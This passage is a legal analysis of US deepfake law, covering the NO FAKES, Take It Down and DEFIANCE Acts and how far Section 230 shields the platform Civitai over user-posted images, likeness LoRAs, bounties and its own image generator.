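In Congress, the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would give everyone in the country a right over realistic computer-made copies of themselves. It defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness. The image does not have to be intimate, so a realistic computer-generated picture of the actress at a premiere would count.

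According to the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, the bill would also make suppliers liable for tools "primarily designed" to generate replicas of specific people without authorization, and these tools would not qualify for the bill's safe harbor for platforms. The coalition is a trade association for the adult industry and a critic of the bill. The actress LoRA fits this description well, but a general adult model and Civitai's generator do not. It is less clear whether Civitai would lose the safe harbor by hosting a LoRA that someone else designed.

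For images, a platform would be liable if it knew the person had not authorized the replica. It would have to remove replicas after a notice and use digital fingerprints to block new uploads of the same material. The Free Speech Coalition puts the maximum liability at $25,000 per work for platforms that follow these rules and $750,000 for those that do not.

The bill would therefore come much closer than the Take It Down Act to requiring the ban that Civitai adopted, but it would still allow some of what Civitai prohibits. The sponsors say that it excludes certain replicas based on recognized First Amendment protections, and a revised version added an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Sen. Blackburn's office. Civitai could also keep likeness models of people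 who had agreed to them.

Supporters of the NO FAKES Act want one right that covers both famous and private people. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of the main sponsors, argued that "people deserve meaningful protections against deceptive deepfakes" (Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026). Critics worry about false removal requests. An uploader could contest a removal, but only with a notarized physical signature, whereas US copyright law accepts an electronic one. The Free Speech Coalition is right that this would discourage people from contesting bad requests, since few would visit a notary to restore a piece of fan art. The Take It Down Act, however, gives uploaders no way to contest a removal.

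Sponsors introduced the current version of the NO FAKES Act on 20 May 2026, the fourth time the proposal had appeared in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, according to Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that a few senators had raised First Amendment concerns but thought they could resolve them before a full Senate vote.

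The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber since. On 30 September Senator Ted Cruz blocked a Blackburn bill that would let people sue over deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). That description fits the NO FAKES Act. One senator's objection can stop the Senate from passing a bill without a formal vote, but it does not kill the bill. The end of this Congress in early January 2027 is a bigger problem, because sponsors would then have to reintroduce the bill.

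The narrower DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue in federal court for at least $150,000, which the Take It Down Act does not. They could sue people who knowingly share or solicit these images, or who make them intending to share them. The actress could sue the user who posted her picture, and possibly someone who offered a bounty for one, but the bill has no provision on supplying a LoRA. The Senate passed it without objection in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law.

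### Does federal law override the state laws?

No federal law now replaces these state laws. The Take It Down Act leaves state laws on NCII in place, according to WashU Law's *Explicit Images*, so the actress could ask Civitai to remove a picture under the federal Act and also sue under state law. Section 230 blocks some state claims against websites, however, and the California and Minnesota laws both expressly leave that protection intact. President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, but an order cannot repeal a state statute by itself.

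The NO FAKES Act would preempt future state laws on digital replicas, according to Blackburn's office, which suggests that existing ones would survive. The 2025 version of the bill exempted state laws already in force at the start of that year, which would protect the ELVIS Act. It also exempted state laws specifically about sexually explicit replicas. That exemption might not protect all of California's amendment or Minnesota's law, because both also cover plain nudity.

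## How far does Section 230 protect Civitai?

Section 230 protects Civitai from most lawsuits over pictures its users post, but probably not from those over pictures its own generator makes. Whether it covers likeness models and bounties is less certain. No court appears to have ruled on any of these activities at Civitai, so these answers rely on cases about other companies.

### The rule and its exceptions

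Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 so that websites could carry other people's posts without having to check every one. It stops courts from treating a website as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The Second Circuit's *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025), from the federal appeals court that covers New York, sets out the usual three-part test. A defendant is immune if:

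- it provides or uses an "interactive computer service", such as a website;
- the claim is based on information from another "information content provider"; and
- the claim would treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information.

Civitai easily meets the first condition. The second depends on who made the content, because an information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing it. Two parties can be responsible for the same picture, so Civitai can't qualify for protection just by showing that a user helped make it.

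A website counts as a content provider only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case is about Roommates.com, a site for finding roommates. As the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* explains, the site required users to select characteristics protected by housing law from a drop-down menu before they could use it. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled in 2008 that this made the site partly responsible for the discriminatory content. But the court left the site immune for discriminatory preferences that some users volunteered in an open comments box.

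Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions, so it would not protect Civitai from criminal charges under the Take It Down Act. It also does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property", and it has narrower exceptions for communications privacy and some sex trafficking claims. Otherwise it provides immunity from federal civil law and from state civil and criminal law, according to a summary by the digital rights group EFF (2019).

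### Pictures that users post

If a user makes an explicit picture of an actress at home and posts it on Civitai, the site has a classic case for Section 230 immunity. A court would very probably dismiss a state-law claim by the actress against Civitai for hosting the picture.

Civitai would probably keep its immunity even if a victim reported a picture and the company refused to remove it. *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges* (Louk, 2026) notes that courts have held since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) that a website is immune even when it knows a post is illegal. This is why the federal removal duty matters so much to victims.

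Section 230 can block claims even from victims of serious abuse. In July 2026 a federal judge dismissed claims that Apple had negligently used weak tools to detect child sexual abuse images. The judge acknowledged the "profound cruelty" the victims had endured but concluded that the claims treated Apple as a publisher (Swift, 2026).

In some courts, recommending a picture is riskier than hosting it. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a 10-year-old girl who died after copying a choking dare from a video that TikTok's algorithm had shown her. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not apply. If Civitai's software promoted the picture of the actress to particular users, she could make the same argument. That argument would probably fail in the Second and Ninth Circuits, which have treated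 recommendations as part of publishing, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026).

### Likeness models

A LoRA that a user uploads is arguably also information from someone else. The nearest precedent is *EZ Lynk*, a case against a company that sold a system that let drivers reprogram their vehicles by downloading "tunes" made by other companies. The federal government sued because many of these tunes disabled emissions controls. The trial court decided that the tunes were "information" under Section 230 and that EZ Lynk merely published them.

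According to Sidley's *Second Circuit Clarifies Scope of Communications Decency Act Immunity* (2025), the government argued on appeal that it was suing the maker and seller of an unlawful tool, not a publisher. The actress could make a similar argument under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which makes it unlawful to distribute a tool whose main purpose is to reproduce a person's likeness. Some courts accept such arguments. The highest court in Massachusetts let the state sue Meta over Instagram's design, though many courts disagree with its approach, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*.

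Civitai has a good reply if the LoRA is on an ordinary model page. It distributes the LoRA the same way it publishes a picture, by letting one user upload it and others download it. The actress would be asking Civitai to take down a user's upload, which is a publisher's decision.

The Second Circuit ruled against EZ Lynk because the government had alleged that the company contributed materially to the illegal tunes. EZ Lynk had allegedly previewed its system for two companies that later made the tunes, and it ran a Facebook group with one of them. Its support staff had reportedly helped drivers who said they wanted to remove emissions controls. The ruling only let the case continue, since the government had not yet proved any of this.

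Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, objects in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) that every app store works with developers to make their apps compatible. His concern is fair, but the allegations against EZ Lynk went further than ordinary technical help. To use the ruling against Civitai, the actress would need evidence that Civitai had specifically encouraged people to make likeness models. Such evidence would be easier to find from before April 2025, when Civitai still let creators earn money from these models. Its ban makes the argument much harder for anything uploaded since.

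Civitai would also have less protection if the user had trained the LoRA with Training Studio, because Civitai's own computers would have made the file from the user's photographs.

### Bounties

Users write the bounties and submit the entries, so the Section 230 analysis begins the same way as it does for models. Payment alone does not change much. In a 2025 trademark case against Teleflora, which runs online stores for florists, a California federal court found that controlling, monitoring and profiting from the offending content did not make Teleflora its creator.

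Civitai's labels on bounties are also weak evidence of material contribution. Many bounties for real people carried a notice about likenesses, with an instruction to keep the images work-safe. The notice may have come from a box that the requester ticked. Such a box would be a little like the menu in the Roommates.com case, except that Roommates.com's questions elicited the unlawful content itself.

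The notices are better evidence that Civitai knew what users were requesting. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, has argued that Section 230 does not let a website knowingly facilitate illegal transactions. Under *Zeran*, knowledge alone doesn't defeat the immunity, so this argument works best when the claim is about the transaction rather than the post.

Two recent Airbnb cases show the difference between regulating a payment and regulating a listing. New Orleans barred Airbnb from collecting a fee for booking an unlicensed rental, and a federal court ruled in 2025 that Section 230 did not prevent this, because Airbnb could still publish the listing. That same summer, a Nevada court accepted Airbnb's Section 230 challenge to a county ordinance that required it to monitor and deactivate listings. Goldman is scornful of the New Orleans ruling, and in practice Airbnb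 would have to check its listings to comply. A court that followed the ruling might still let a state punish Civitai for paying out a reward for an illegal LoRA, even if the state could not make Civitai delete the request. Civitai's new service for hiring creators is closer to Airbnb's booking business than bounties are, because Civitai holds the payment until the buyer accepts the work. But the New Orleans ruling relied on Airbnb's fee, and Civitai does not yet charge one.

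### Pictures that Civitai generates

Suppose a user loads the actress LoRA into Civitai's online generator and asks for a nude picture. The user chooses the person and the nudity, but Civitai's computers make the whole image.

The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* describes two opposing views on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. The lawyer Louis Shaheen reads the statute as protecting AI companies because their output comes from users' prompts, though he thinks this protection is too broad. The lawyer Graham Ryan expects courts to refuse immunity where the AI contributes materially to the content.

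The few relevant rulings favor Ryan's view. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued over Facebook ads that used his likeness to promote scams. A federal court in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because the parties had a factual dispute over whether Meta's advertising tools contributed to what made the ads illegal.

*Bouck v. Meta*, decided in March 2026, is more directly about generative AI. Investors lost money in a penny-stock scam after seeing ads on Facebook and Instagram, some with fake endorsements from well-known people. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which generates text and images for ads. When a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an ad about making 10% a week, it added lines of its own, including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" (Tushnet, 2026, *Meta’s AI assistance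 to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*). The judge ruled that such language was "still the creation of Meta", even though the scammers had inspired it, and refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

On the same day, the same judge applied Section 230 to dismiss the claims in *Suddeth v. Meta*, which involved a similar scam. These plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, not that its AI had written them (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*).

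Civitai could argue that Meta's tool invented the scammers' false promises, while Civitai's user asked for the illegal image. That difference is real but probably isn't enough to protect Civitai. The user typed a few words, and the software turned them into a nude that people could mistake for a photograph. That realism is a large part of what makes the image unlawful.

Law professor Jess Miers has argued that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around its reasonable safeguards, Reason reported. This argument would help Civitai if the user had hidden the actress's identity behind a meaningless trigger word. But it mainly concerns whether Civitai was at fault, while protection under Section 230 depends on who created the content.

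*Bouck* is an early ruling by one trial judge, who had to assume that the investors' allegations were true. It does not bind other courts, and the Ninth Circuit may never endorse it, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out. Even so, a site that generates pictures itself would be unwise to count on Section 230.

Civitai would normally be immune for hosting a picture that a user posts in its public gallery. It may lose that immunity if a court decides that it helped to create the picture, which would then no longer be entirely someone else's information. Civitai can still use AI to filter content without losing immunity, because the same federal court that decided *Forrest* and *Bouck* found in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) that a platform could use AI for moderation and remain protected.

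### The disagreement over state likeness rights

A victim may be able to avoid Section 230 by suing under a state right of publicity. Section 230 exempts intellectual property claims, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether that includes claims under a state right of publicity.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the publisher of an adult magazine sued companies that provided web hosting and payment services to sites displaying its images. The Ninth Circuit decided that Section 230's exemption for intellectual property claims covers only federal law, such as copyright. It reasoned that state laws vary so much that exposing websites to all of them would defeat the purpose of Section 230. The companies were therefore immune from the publisher's state right of publicity claim.

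The Third Circuit disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a television news anchor, had found a security-camera photograph of herself in a dating advertisement on Facebook. The court ruled that "any law" includes state law and let her claim proceed. But the court considered only a Pennsylvania statute that protects the commercial value of a person's likeness and left other states' laws for later cases.

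Civitai appears to be based in Boise, Idaho, which is in the Ninth Circuit. A federal court there or in California would follow *CCBill* and dismiss a state publicity claim over a user's LoRA. The actress would do better in the Third Circuit, which includes Delaware. If Civitai is incorporated in Delaware, as many startups are, she could sue it there and rely on *Hepp*.

Tennessee is in the Sixth Circuit, which does not appear to have settled the question. An ELVIS Act claim would have a reasonable chance there because Tennessee law describes a person's likeness as property, and Goldman notes that courts outside the Ninth Circuit have not widely accepted *CCBill*. But the ELVIS Act covers noncommercial uses, so it is less like an ordinary intellectual property law than the Pennsylvania law was.

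The disagreement is unlikely to help anyone suing under California's deepfake law or Minnesota's nudification law, because those laws protect privacy and safety, not property.

A federal likeness right could end the disagreement. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act classified itself as an intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230. If Congress enacted that wording, Section 230 would not bar claims under the Act anywhere, including in the Ninth Circuit, because *CCBill* exempts federal intellectual property claims. Civitai would then have to rely on the bill's own safe harbor.

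### Does the Take It Down Act override Section 230?

The Take It Down Act's removal duty penalizes websites for leaving up users' posts, but Section 230 generally protects them from such penalties. Congress did not specify how the two laws apply together.

Louk, a deputy city attorney in San Francisco writing in a personal capacity, describes what may be the majority view, that the Take It Down Act removes Section 230 protection. Section 230 does not limit enforcement of section 223 of the Communications Act, and Louk writes that the Act is codified there. The law firm Proskauer (2025) uses the same reasoning to conclude that Section 230 would not block the FTC from enforcing the removal duty.

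This reasoning is flawed because only the Act's criminal offenses are in section 223, as subsection (h). The removal duty comes from a separate part of the Act, which does not amend section 223 and is codified as section 223a. Read literally, the exemption therefore covers the crime of publishing NCII but not the duty to remove it.

The FTC would probably still win. The removal duty applies mainly to sites that host users' posts, so it would have almost no effect if Section 230 blocked it. Courts try not to read a statute in a way that makes it pointless, and they usually let a newer, more specific law prevail over an older, general one. No court appears to have ruled on this yet.

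The actress herself still could not sue Civitai under the Act. Proskauer expects platforms to keep their immunity against individuals who sue under state law instead, and for images that nobody has reported. State attorneys general might argue that ignoring a removal request is an unfair business practice under their own consumer laws, but Civitai could reply that this still treats it as the publisher. Louk also describes this narrower view, in which the Act overrides Section 230 only when the federal government enforces the removal duty. It fits the Act better than the view that the Act abolished the immunity for NCII altogether.

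### What claimants must still prove

A company that loses its immunity is not automatically liable. The investors in *Bouck* got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta had helped to write the fraudulent ads. In June 2026 the judge dismissed their case anyway, because that argument made it a securities fraud case, and federal law bars bringing such cases as class actions under state law. Roommates.com also won in the end, when the Ninth Circuit decided in 2012 that the housing laws did not apply to choosing a roommate.

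The actress would have similar trouble proving what Civitai knew. In his March ruling, the *Bouck* judge accepted that Meta might have known about the fraud because its automated review had processed "facially ridiculous" ads. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor at Harvard, objects that this penalizes Meta for reviewing ads at all. The actress could similarly argue that Civitai knew what it was making once its software had processed her name and the word "nude". But she would probably need more evidence, because a nude picture does not suggest a lack of consent as plainly as an impossible investment return suggests fraud.

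The closest test for open models is a class action against xAI (renamed SpaceXAI in July 2026). Three Tennessee teenagers filed it in federal court in California in March, alleging that people had used the company's AI to turn photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. According to NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, two more plaintiffs joined in July, and the plaintiffs added Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. The claims include negligence, defective design, producing child sexual abuse material and benefiting from sex trafficking.

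The plaintiffs allege that an app on one perpetrator's phone relied on Stability AI's image tools. Stability AI generally can't see what people make with its downloadable models, but the plaintiffs say it could have restricted them and chose not to. Their lawyer points out that Stability AI filtered sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 and later relaxed its restrictions after users complained.

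Stability AI made its own model, so its claim to immunity is weaker than Civitai's is for a user's LoRA. The claims against SpaceXAI are more relevant to Civitai's online generator, because Grok makes images for users on the company's own systems. No court appears to have decided yet whether Section 230 blocks that case, and a ruling might not settle much about pictures of adults, because some of the claims depend on laws about children and trafficking.

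Women have brought a separate class action over sexual deepfakes made with Grok. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported that the judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, but that ruling was about where and when the case would proceed. No private lawsuit over deepfakes appears to name Civitai, although one filed in a state court could easily have gone unreported.
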